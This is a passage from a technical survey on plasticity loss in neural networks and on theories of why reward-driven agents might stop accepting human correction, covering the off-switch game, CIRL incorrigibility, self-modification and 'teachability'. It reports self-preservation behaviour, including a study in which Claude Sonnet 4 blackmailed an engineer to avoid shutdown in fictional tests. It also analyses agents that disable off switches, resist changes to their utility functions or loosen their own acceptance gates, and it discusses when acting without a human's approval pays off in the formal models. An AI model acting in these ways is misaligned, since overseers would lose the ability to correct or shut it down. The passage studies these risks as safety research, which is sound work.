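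Igl and colleagues suggest that a network keeps using features it learned earlier if they are fairly useful for the new data, even when new features would generalize better. They tested this by varying how much of the early data was correct. Early features that supported only about 30% accuracy on the final task did little harm, while features that supported about 60% clearly lowered the final accuracy. Dead units are unlikely to be the main cause of the lower accuracy, because the networks with the worst early data recovered well.

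A fresh network that learned to copy a damaged network's answers on the training images did as well on new images as one trained on correct data throughout. Similarly, periodically replacing a PPO agent's network with a new one trained to imitate it improved scores on unseen levels of several video games. This suggests that temporary changes in the data harm reinforcement learning agents in the same way.

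### Long training on data that doesn't change

Experiments on language models by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues provide evidence about both shifting targets and long training. They trained models of eight sizes, from 5 to 314 million parameters, on repeated cycles of the eight languages described earlier. All of the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, the probe task. The two smallest began to slow right after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The researchers reset the optimizer before each language, so its outdated running averages can't be the cause.

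They fitted a power law to the point at which the loss began:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \, P^{0.8269}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, excluding the table that turns tokens into vectors, and $T$ is the number of training stages, each with 5 billion tokens of one language. A model ten times larger can train only about 6.7 times as long before it starts to lose plasticity. The formula puts this point at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Both figures are far outside the range of the experiment, and the curve fit two of the eight models poorly.

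The researchers then trained the three smallest sizes, up to 27 million parameters, on a constant mixture of the eight languages. These models also lost plasticity, so the loss doesn't require shifting data either. The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens to do worse on the probe than at its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages rotated. Rotation may therefore speed up the loss, but the two figures have different baselines because the first test came after 5 billion tokens with the constant mixture and 40 billion with rotation.

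None of the usual internal symptoms explained the decline. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight size fell between the eighth and twentieth cycles as the model lost plasticity. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant, but the 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse after its share of dormant units stopped rising.

Larger models show a related problem. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applied SFT to successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. Before SFT, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After SFT, it scored about 3% lower on following instructions and 2% lower on standard benchmarks. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

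Both results agree with the power law. But a model can still learn after passing the predicted point. Meta pretrained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens and then turned it into a working assistant.

The overtrained models were also fragile, which is different from being slow to learn. Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models and found that it did more damage the longer the models had been pretrained. They explain this with a simple linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$, but noise can then distort that feature, which raises the loss by about $c\sigma$, where $c$ depends on the amount of noise. If $c = 0.5$, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and the noise raises it by 1, while for a feature of strength 0.3 the loss falls by 0.09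 and rises by 0.15. Learning the weaker feature therefore improves the network before the noise is added but makes it worse afterwards. SFT also disturbs weights that the model relies on, although it isn't random noise. Much of this damage is forgetting, but the lower score on following instructions means that the new task suffered too.

How pretraining ends may matter as much as how long it lasts. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and smaller steps keep training stable at sharper curvature. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied two models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining. The models' sensitivity to noise was also flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply. In SmolLM3, one of the two, forgetting after SFT increased at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge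 that this evidence is only correlational.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this by pretraining models with and without the final decrease in learning rate. Without it, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.8 points below the best alternative before SFT and 1.1 points above it afterwards. But a low final learning rate can't fully explain the fragility, because Springer and colleagues' small models all finished with a learning rate of zero, and the ones trained for longer were more fragile.

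Weight decay also affects later learning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including avoiding harmful answers. The usual strength is 0.1. For reasoning tasks, the best strength was 1.0 in models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 in a model pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter. At 140 tokens per parameter, raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.3 slightly worsened the pretraining loss, from 2.609 to 2.621, but improved results after fine-tuning.

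Han, Bordt and colleagues treat the final score as a measure of plasticity, although it also reflects what a model knew before fine-tuning. They found, for example, that stronger weight decay made information about a text's topic and sentiment easier to extract from a model's features. In a later article, *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), they leave open whether the benefit extends to much larger models or those that rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

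Long training can therefore damage a model's ability to learn even when there is no reward and the data doesn't change, at least in small models. The learning rate and weight decay also affect how well a model learns afterwards.

### Too much imitation before reward training

SFT can also make a model harder to improve with reward. *When RL Fails after SFT* compares two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, one trained for 2 passes through a set of worked mathematics solutions and the other for 32. Their pass@1 on MATH500 was similar, at 15.2% and 15.8%, but token entropy was 0.184 nats after 2 passes and only 0.024 after 32. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, including a repaired version of the overtrained model:

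| | 2 passes | 32 passes | 32 passes, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 9.1 | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.0 | 14.9 | 17.5 |
| Gain | 7.9 | 4.9 | 12.1 |

The repair first averages the overtrained weights with those of the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{fused}} = 0.5\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + 0.5\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

It then finds the units that contribute most to the model's overconfident predictions and resets them to their base-model values. The averaging alone raised the final score from 14.9 to 17.0, and the resets added another 0.5. The large gain after repair partly reflects the lower starting score, but the final score was at least as good as that of the model with 2 passes. Too much SFT had a smaller effect on an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to use tools, lowering its average final score by 1.3 points.

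It is unclear whether the overtrained model's problem was in its network or its data. Its low entropy left it with few alternatives to learn from. But its gradients during reinforcement learning were also larger than the other model's, while its weights moved less, which suggests that the updates partly canceled out. The repair both increased entropy and undid half of the weight changes, so its success doesn't show which was the problem.

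In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) found that the model that scores best after SFT can do worst in later RL training. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-3B between 1 and 5.8 passes of SFT on programming problems, followed by 400 steps of GRPO. More SFT raised the initial pass@1 from 15.1% to 18.7% but lowered the best pass@10 reached during GRPO from 80.6% to 48.1%. Developers commonly choose the version with the highest pass@1, which here was the worst starting point for GRPO.

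Those peak scores used 20 attempts per problem. A test run after training, with 128 attempts per problem, gave a much smaller gap, 59.7% against 55.3%. On that test, GRPO had lowered pass@10 in every version of the model, by 6.7 points after the least SFT and 14.8 points after the most.

Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to a missing learning signal. With eight answers per prompt, all eight fail more than half the time once the success rate is below 8.3%, since $(1 - 0.083)^8 \approx 0.5$. In one run of the model with the most SFT, pass@1 fell to 2% by step 200. At that rate, all eight answers fail in 85% of groups, and those groups provide no learning signal. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B started with a success rate of 35% to 41%, far above the threshold, and it improved slightly regardless of how much SFT it had received.

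The threshold explains why a model might stay stuck, but not why its success rate fell from 18.7%. The researchers also tried label smoothing, a form of SFT that leaves some probability on every token. That model began GRPO with a pass@1 of 60%, but its best pass@10 was only 21.4%. A KL penalty didn't help either. Something besides a missing signal must have contributed to these failures.

In both studies, the damage happened before the model received any reward. Neither group tested whether the overtrained models could still learn from further SFT, which would have supplied the answers the models no longer produced themselves.

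### What the reward objective leaves out

Even where reward doesn't cause the damage, training for reward may do nothing to prevent it, depending on what the objective includes. An agent that maximizes long-term reward has a reason to gather information, as the Gittins index illustrates. Suppose an experiment reduces reward by 5 units and has a 20% chance of revealing a method that yields 0.1 more per step. The expected benefit is 0.02 per remaining step, so the experiment is worthwhile only if future steps count as more than 250. With a discount factor of 0.99, they count as about 100, and the agent should skip the experiment. With 0.999, they count as about 1,000, and it should go ahead. A longer horizon can therefore prevent premature exploitation.

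Raising the discount factor isn't enough, because the agent also has to consider how new information would change its later choices. A greedy bandit agent compares only average rewards, so its discount factor doesn't affect its behavior. In the usual reward training of language models, an answer doesn't affect the next prompt, and the horizon ends with the answer. An unusual answer may teach the model something useful for later prompts, but the answer's reward doesn't include this benefit.

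A network's loss of its ability to learn is different, because expected reward, $J(\theta)$, does not include it at any horizon. The agent chooses actions, while the training algorithm changes the weights. $J$ depends on the weights only through the probabilities they give to actions, so two networks with the same policy have the same $J$, even if one can still learn quickly and the other can barely learn. Plasticity injection can produce such a pair.

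This argument explains why training for reward doesn't select against wear, but not why wear happens. It also applies to pretraining, where the loss depends only on the model's current predictions. Yano and colleagues point out more generally that choosing the best model at each stage of training need not produce the best final model. In their results and those on weight decay, some models with a better pretraining loss did worse after fine-tuning.

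Meta-learning changes what the objective counts by scoring a learner after it has learned. In a common form, it searches for an update rule $U$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J\left(U^K(\theta)\right)\right]$$

where $U^K(\theta)$ stands for the weights after $K$ updates. A rule that quickly wears out the network now gets a low score. The reward can be the same as before, since only the time of measurement has changed.

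*Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (Goldie, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to learn an update rule for reinforcement learning. Its inputs and structure draw on known remedies for plasticity loss, shifting data and poor exploration. After meta-training on one environment or a small set, the rule matched or beat standard optimizers. This shows that optimizing for reward is compatible with protecting later learning, but not that meta-learning would discover the remedies unaided, since they were built into the design.

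Meta-learning has a limited horizon, however. *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021) notes that most methods optimize performance after $K$ updates and assume that the benefit will last for the rest of the learner's lifetime. Scoring a rule after 1,000 updates would favor one that speeds up early learning, even if it ruins the network by the 10,000th update. The paper's method extends this horizon by continuing to update the learner and using the result as a target, but it also stops after a finite number of steps.

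Counting later performance can also create unwanted incentives. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can improve their scores by changing the data they will receive. A content recommender, for instance, might change its users' preferences instead of serving them better. In a simulated version of this problem, strong meta-learners improved their performance by shifting the distribution of users. A system doesn't choose its weight updates directly, but it can influence them through the data it produces, and meta-learning may reward it for doing so.

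### How far reward is responsible for each failure

Reward is at most an indirect cause of plasticity loss. Long training can cause it without reward, and so can changing data. For example, an agent that learned from shifting labels could lose a great deal of plasticity. Reinforcement learning makes the loss more likely because an agent keeps changing its own targets and inputs as it improves. If the targets were stable and the weights well controlled, an agent that pursued reward might lose little plasticity.

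Primacy bias doesn't require reward either, since early data can permanently reduce an image classifier's accuracy on new images. The complete failures at high replay ratios came largely from runaway value estimates. Hussing and colleagues curbed these without changing the reward, so the estimation method contributed more to the failures than the objective did.

Reward is most directly the cause in premature exploitation. This failure requires a learner that chooses its own data, and it occurs when the learner stops exploring because it pursues reward greedily or short-sightedly. An agent can pursue reward and still explore well if its horizon is long enough and its algorithm accounts for the value of information.

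The cause of entropy collapse is more mixed. Reward training concentrates probability on whatever scores best, but SFT has a similar effect when a model imitates a small set of examples for too long, as the fall from 0.184 to 0.024 nats illustrates. Losing entropy matters more in reward training, however, because the model has to produce a good answer before it can learn from it.

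## Theories of how a reward-driven agent could stop responding to correction

The failures described so far can happen by accident, in an agent that gains nothing from ignoring people. Theorists have also asked whether a capable agent might stop responding to correction because that serves its goal, or as a by-product of pursuing the goal well. In one account, correction is information that flows from people to the agent, and the flow may shrink as the agent gains control. In another, an agent defers to people only while it is unsure what they want. A third account concerns agents that can change how they learn. All three use mathematical models of idealized agents, so most of the disagreement is about whether the assumptions hold for real ones.

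### Correction as a flow of information

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define plasticity as the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. A probe task measures something else, namely how fast a learner improves, so "responsiveness" is a clearer name for their quantity here. In its simplest form, it is the directed information from the observations $O$ to the actions $A$ over $n$ steps:

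$$I(O_{1:n} \to A_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(O_{1:i};\, A_i \mid A_{1:i-1})$$

Each term measures, in bits, how much the observations so far reduce uncertainty about the next action, given the earlier actions.

Suppose an overseer tells an agent to continue or to stop, with equal odds at every step. An agent that always obeys has a responsiveness of 1 bit per step, one that obeys 90% of the time has 0.53 bits, and one that ignores the overseer has 0. An agent that always does the opposite also has 1 bit, because responsiveness measures how strongly the agent's actions depend on the instruction, not whether the agent obeys it.

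Empowerment is the same kind of quantity as responsiveness, but it runs in the other direction, from an agent's actions to its later observations. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's responsiveness equals its environment's empowerment. The proof is short because their definitions treat agent and environment alike, each as a rule that turns the history so far into the next signal. In their example, two poker players, Alice and Bob, are each other's environment. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can choose from, and the more her play can influence Bob's.

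An agent's total responsiveness to its environment is a poor measure of whether a human overseer can correct it, because the environment also contains web pages, other users and chance events. An agent could respond strongly to all of these and not at all to its overseer, and researchers can't detect this unless they measure its responsiveness to the overseer separately. If the overseer were the agent's entire environment, the total would equal the overseer's power over the agent, and nobody could correct an agent whose total was zero.

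Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't maximize its empowerment and its responsiveness at the same time, because the sum of the two over the same period can't exceed a ceiling that depends on the number of possible actions and observations. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end of the row, coin flips control the light and the mouse can only react to it. At the other end, the mouse controls the light completely, so it learns nothing new by looking at it.

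This suggests an argument about correction, in which pursuing reward leads an agent to gain control, more control makes it less responsive, and people therefore lose their influence over it. Each step can be disputed. Many rewards can only be earned by responding; a thermostat, for example, has to react to the temperature. The limit on responsiveness and control combined is also high. With 1,024 possible actions and as many observations, it is about ten bits per step, and obeying a yes-or-no instruction takes one, which leaves about nine for control. The limit applies only within a single stretch of time, so an agent can listen first and act later. Even if total responsiveness falls, the overseer's share of it may not.

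### An agent that seeks out noise

It might seem safest to train agents to be as responsive as possible. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, worked out what such an agent would do. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a situation as an immediate payoff plus the discounted value of whatever follows. In theirs, the payoff is responsiveness and there is no other reward:

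$$V(s,a) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a' \mid s,a,s')}{q(a' \mid s,a)} + \gamma V(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ and $a$ are the last state and action, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next ones. The denominator $q$ is the average probability of $a'$ over all the states that could have followed. The reward is therefore highest in unpredictable surroundings. It is zero if only one state could have followed, because $\pi$ and $q$ are then equal, and 2 bits if four states were equally likely and the agent takes a different action in each.

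Lucas and Precup tested this in a small grid with two rooms. In one room the agent could move freely, and in the other every action sent it to a random square of that room. The agent headed for the random room, where its actions depended on its position but had no effect on where it went next. In a smaller test with two states and two actions, the agent reached about 0.92 bits of responsiveness, out of a possible 1, and zero empowerment. They call the work preliminary, and their equation doesn't exactly match the original definition.

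A preference for being as responsive as possible would also make an agent poorly suited to human correction. By this measure, the agent would be more responsive to an overseer who gave random orders than to one with a consistent policy. If an overseer always ended a task after 100 steps, the order to stop would add nothing to the agent's responsiveness, even if the agent obeyed every time, because the order was completely predictable. Abel and colleagues prove that responsiveness is always zero in a fully deterministic environment. People want a correctable agent to respond to the right signals, which is narrower than responding to as much as possible.

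The measure also doesn't require a response to last. A language model with frozen weights can be highly responsive, following every instruction in a conversation, without learning anything that carries over to the next one. Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that measures how observations influence an agent's internal state instead of its actions. That would be closer to what correction through retraining requires, although the weights could still change in the wrong direction.

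### Deference that depends on doubt

An agent may receive a correction and still have no reason to act on it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is unsure how good an action it is considering would be for a human. The robot can act without asking, which is one way to bypass its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows what the action is worth, and the robot aims to do what is best for the human.

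Suppose the action is worth +10 or −10 with equal odds. Acting is then worth 0 on average. A human who never errs would allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the robot is 99% confident that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, so the advantage of waiting shrinks to 0.1. If the human also makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, waiting is worth only

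$$0.99 \times 0.95 \times 10 \;-\; 0.01 \times 0.05 \times 10 \approx 9.4$$

and the robot does better by acting alone.

| Robot's confidence in the action | Acting | Waiting, human never errs | Waiting, human errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

In this example, waiting is better exactly when the human is less likely to err than the robot is to be wrong. The stakes also matter. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −10, a robot with 99% confidence would value acting at −0.1 and waiting for the same fallible human at 8.9. A robot therefore has to be confident that a mistake is unlikely or would do little harm before it bypasses the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the calculation to any beliefs about the action and the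 human.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human never errs, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain, waiting is optimal only with a human who never errs. They also derived a formula for the incentive to wait when the robot's belief follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

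$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\dot\pi^H] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot\pi^H$ is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that the human overrides the robot's best guess. As evidence accumulates, $\sigma^2$ shrinks and so does the positive term. The remaining term is negative if the human ever overrides the robot by mistake. Ordinary learning could therefore gradually remove the robot's reason to defer.

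### Does reward training produce that kind of certainty?

A conventional reinforcement learning agent starts with no doubt about its objective, because the algorithm takes the reward its designers supply as given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that such an agent has an incentive to disable its off switch unless the human is perfectly rational. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers the same situation, in which an agent treats its goal as settled and human intervention as interference with no corrective value.

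But a model can still be uncertain about what people want when its policy entropy is low, as it often is after reward training. A robot that always asks before acting has zero policy entropy and may be very unsure of its objective. Entropy collapse is therefore not evidence that a model has lost this reason to defer. It is also unclear whether language models weigh decisions this way. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses decision theory to analyze the game but notes that nothing in the transformer architecture, which most language models use, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximizing expected utility.

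Even if an agent does reason this way, it may be right to bypass people. If the robot's 99% confidence and its estimate of the human's errors are both accurate, acting alone is better for the human too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let its passenger switch it off. The danger is unjustified confidence. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective.

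### Doubt may not be enough

The more common criticism is that uncertainty provides less protection than it appears to in the game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, a robot must be uncertain to keep its off switch, but uncertainty alone is not enough. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the original result assumes an agent already trying to maximize human utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. An agent unsure about some other goal would have no particular reason to consult people about it.

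An agent can also ignore correction because it is uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with an agent that learns about human preferences from human advice. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the human, with equal odds, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the code makes the agent calculate the risky action's value as 2 or 54. The faulty agent is uncertain which value is right, but both exceed 1, so no advice can change its choice. It ignores an instruction to shut down for the same reason. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5, more than the gains in the other cases can make up.

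Hard-coding the agent to obey the shutdown instruction raises the best achievable average to 0.9. However, if the agent can avoid the situation where the human can give that instruction, it will, and the average becomes negative again. Carey concludes that protection should depend on one small part of the system that people can verify, rather than on everything the agent believes being correct.

The correction signal may be unreliable. Neth describes an assistant, Rob, that is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Asking stops being worthwhile if Rob mistakes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, more than about 1.2% of the time. Neth also questions whether agents will always value information. Under some decision rules that give extra weight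 to the worst case, an agent should avoid information because it can mislead. An agent that isn't sure it will update its beliefs correctly can also have reason to refuse free information.

Private information weakens the result further. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) models a human and an agent who each know things the other doesn't. The agent sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational, and letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make it defer less. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) adds a second agent and finds cases in which an agent becomes more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational.

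Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another problem with their game: the human is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, a robot might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide. In the example with 99% confidence, a robot that could learn the action's value without error would get 9.9 this way, compared with 9.4 from deferring to the fallible human.

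Some researchers are trying to design agents that would still accept correction after becoming certain about their task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent separate values for obeying commands, keeping its off switch accessible and telling the truth. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept updates.

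### Which agents want to change themselves

An agent that could edit its own learning process might make later correction ineffective, so that it would not need to resist it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the agent's incentive to do this depends on how it evaluates the future. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function, which scores outcomes, with one that gives every outcome the top score.

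A hedonistic agent scores future events with whatever utility function it will have by then, so it uses the bug to make itself satisfied with any position and stops caring about chess. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but predicts its future as if its policy could not change. It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it accounts for how a modification would change its later actions. It leaves the bug alone because a version of itself that was satisfied with any position would win fewer games.

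Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent with an optimal initial policy will modify itself only in ways that keep its behavior optimal under its original utility function. This is desirable only if that function is correct. If the designers made a mistake and want to change the function, the agent will resist. If the agent is supposed to refine its utility function as it learns about human values, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. It may also deliberately remove its tendency to explore, since exploration usually lowers expected utility, and so start exploiting what it knows too early.

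The model assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time and knows what each would do. Current reward-trained systems are far from this, because a training algorithm chooses their weight updates. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not count as self-modification in this framework, because the agent's rule for turning its history into actions stays fixed even as its behavior changes. The model better fits agents that can edit their own code, prompts, tools or memory.

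### When self-improvement undermines learning

Changes that help an agent now can harm its later learning, even if it has no wish to avoid correction. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this the utility-learning tension. The agent accepts changes that raise its utility on the evidence at hand, but these changes also enlarge the family of models it can choose from, until it no longer has enough data to choose well.

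VC dimension measures the size of a family of models by the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. Suppose an agent classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial of degree $d$. Such a polynomial can change sign up to $d$ times, so the family has a VC dimension of $d+1$. With degree 9, the agent can fit any labels on ten points, including random ones, so a perfect fit to ten human corrections would be no evidence that the agent had learned the rule behind them.

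Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can still learn if and only if there is a finite VC dimension for the combined family of all models that its own rule for accepting changes could ever lead it to. Learning here means that, whatever distribution the data come from, enough examples make it very likely that the agent finds a model nearly as good as the best in the family. An agent that fits polynomials and can keep raising their degree without limit fails this condition, because the combined family has infinite VC dimension even though each family along the way has a finite one.

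Their remedy is a two-gate rule for accepting changes:

1. The new model's error on separate validation data must be lower than the old model's by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest plausible measurement error and $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having.
2. The new family of models must lie within a larger family that the designers fixed in advance, with a VC dimension no greater than a limit suited to the amount of data.

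For example, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01 and $\tau$ be 0.005. If the old model has a measured error of 0.200, the new one needs 0.175 or less. The old model's true error is then at least 0.190 and the new one's is at most 0.185, so the true error falls by at least 0.005. The rule also limits the number of changes. If the first model's true error is 0.20 and the best model in the permitted family has 0.10, the agent can make at most 20 changes.

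The theorem assumes that all examples come independently from one fixed distribution. People often correct a model because circumstances or their wishes have changed, and this assumption excludes such changes. The theorem's guarantee is also a worst-case one, and losing it doesn't mean that learning fails in practice. Networks large enough to memorize random labels often classify new examples well. Without a limit, an agent could keep enlarging its family of models, but Wang and colleagues show that it will do so only under additional assumptions, including a utility function that directly rewards larger families.

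More importantly for correction, the theorem rules out families of models that are too large, whereas plasticity loss leaves a network able to learn too few models. A family with only one model has a VC dimension of zero and counts as learnable under the theorem, because the learner trivially finds the best model available, yet no correction could change that learner. The results about learning within a limited family also assume that training finds the model that fits the data best, or one close to it, but training may fail to do so in a network full of dead units.

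Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two-gate rule also has a practical weakness. If the agent can edit the gates, it may come under pressure to loosen them. People therefore have to enforce the rule from outside or protect it with another gate, which also needs protection.

### Teachability

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a position paper by Wang, Dorchen and Jin for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies these ideas to AI safety. It defines a self-modifying agent as teachable if it can still absorb new human information after any sequence of changes that its safeguards permit. Corrections have to change the agent's behavior in a way that generalizes, so an agent that complies with every correction but treats each one as an isolated exception is not teachable.

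Their term for the opposite is structural incorrigibility, in which correction fails because of what the learner has become and not because the agent opposes it. They describe three ways this could happen:

- The agent discards concepts that don't help it earn reward, such as consent or deception, and can then no longer represent what a correction is about.
- It changes its update rule so that human feedback counts for less and less while task reward keeps its full weight.
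- It adopts a rule for approving changes that rejects anything that would make it more teachable.

Wang and colleagues also argue that agents may have an incentive to become less teachable, because correction can lower their expected utility. This is plausible for the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe, whose utility function is fixed. A robot in the off-switch game has the opposite incentive as long as it is unsure about human goals, because correction gives it evidence about them. The incentive depends on the agent's goal and beliefs, so Wang and colleagues propose that agents should be unable to change their own uncertainty about human goals.

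Their experiment supports a much narrower claim. They trained a small classifier on artificial data, either stopping at a fixed training budget or continuing well past it, and then gave both versions the same corrections:

| | Stopped at the budget | Continued past it |
|---|---|---|
| Total of all step sizes | 2.40 | 5.76 |
| Test accuracy before correction | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
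| Improvement from the corrections | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |
| Improvement per unit of weight change | 0.080 ± 0.052 | 0.061 ± 0.039 |

The averages fit the theory. Further training hardly changed accuracy, but corrections then achieved about 12% less, or 23% less for the same amount of weight change. However, the ranges overlap almost completely, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The corrections also did very little for either version. Wang and colleagues call the experiment a toy example. The classifier didn't modify itself or pursue a reward, so the experiment could at most show that longer training makes a model harder to correct.

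One kind of proposed safeguard reserves some capacity for correction, such as an adapter that only human feedback can train, though this may reduce performance somewhat. The other rejects any change that reduces teachability below a set level. Applying that limit requires measuring teachability, and the main suggestion is to apply a fixed batch of corrections and see how far the model's behavior changes. This test doesn't depend on the theory of self-modification, so researchers can also use it on ordinary models after reward training.

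## Whether retraining still corrects a model after reward training

People who want to change how a model behaves usually train it further. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe how lost plasticity could interfere: if a model can no longer update its internal representations, corrective fine-tuning may stop working. They add that too much plasticity would also be a problem, because good behavior might not last. Spelled out, the worry about lost plasticity needs three premises:

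1. Reward training lowers plasticity in models like those that companies deploy.
2. The loss affects the updates that correction depends on.
3. Developers would not notice the loss, or could not repair it.

The conclusion follows only if all of its premises hold. A model that had lost a little plasticity might only need more training steps, and a developer who noticed a serious loss could return to an earlier version of the model.

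Retraining can fail in three ways that look alike from outside. Incapacity, the only one of the three that is a loss of plasticity, means the network can't fit the corrective data even when people supply the right answers. Missing samples means the network could learn from the right answers, but the training method depends on the model to produce them, and it never does. Unwillingness means the model could change but behaves during training in a way that protects its existing behavior.

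### Whether deployed models have lost plasticity

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that making a model larger delays its loss of plasticity but can't prevent it, and they call the loss an "extremely general property of neural network training". This supports the first premise only in part, because their models received no reward and the largest was a tiny fraction of the size of a deployed model.

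Companies that retrain their own models provide more direct evidence, and it suggests the opposite. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. The model took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

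The researchers first applied supervised fine-tuning with about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. When they used transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, or about 1% with nearly three times as much data. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked equally well. Better data fixed most of the problem, so the model's plasticity can't have been the main obstacle, though the first result alone might have suggested that the model was hard to correct.

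The choice of training data also affected how well the correction generalized. Training on scenarios much like the tests lowered the rate measured on those tests but did not reduce misbehavior in a separate automated audit. Such a correction would not meet the standard of teachability, which requires changes that generalize.

OpenAI's GPT-4o changed even faster. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. After they retrained it on secure code for 35 steps, using about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. On a wider range of tests, some bad behaviors were still more common after 180 steps of retraining than they had been originally. The researchers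 warn that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

Neither group compared its model with a copy from before reward training, so both models may have lost some plasticity. GPT-4o's bad behavior was also recent and came from a short round of SFT, and behavior strengthened by a long reward run could be harder to remove. Still, a model that changes this much after 120 examples has not lost its general ability to learn from corrections.

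### When the model never produces the wanted answer

A more plausible reason for correction to fail is that the model rarely produces the behavior its developers want to reward. Suppose that reward training has taught a model to delete files without asking, and its developers now want to reward asking for permission. If the model asks only once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight answers gives it anything to learn from, as in the earlier GRPO example.

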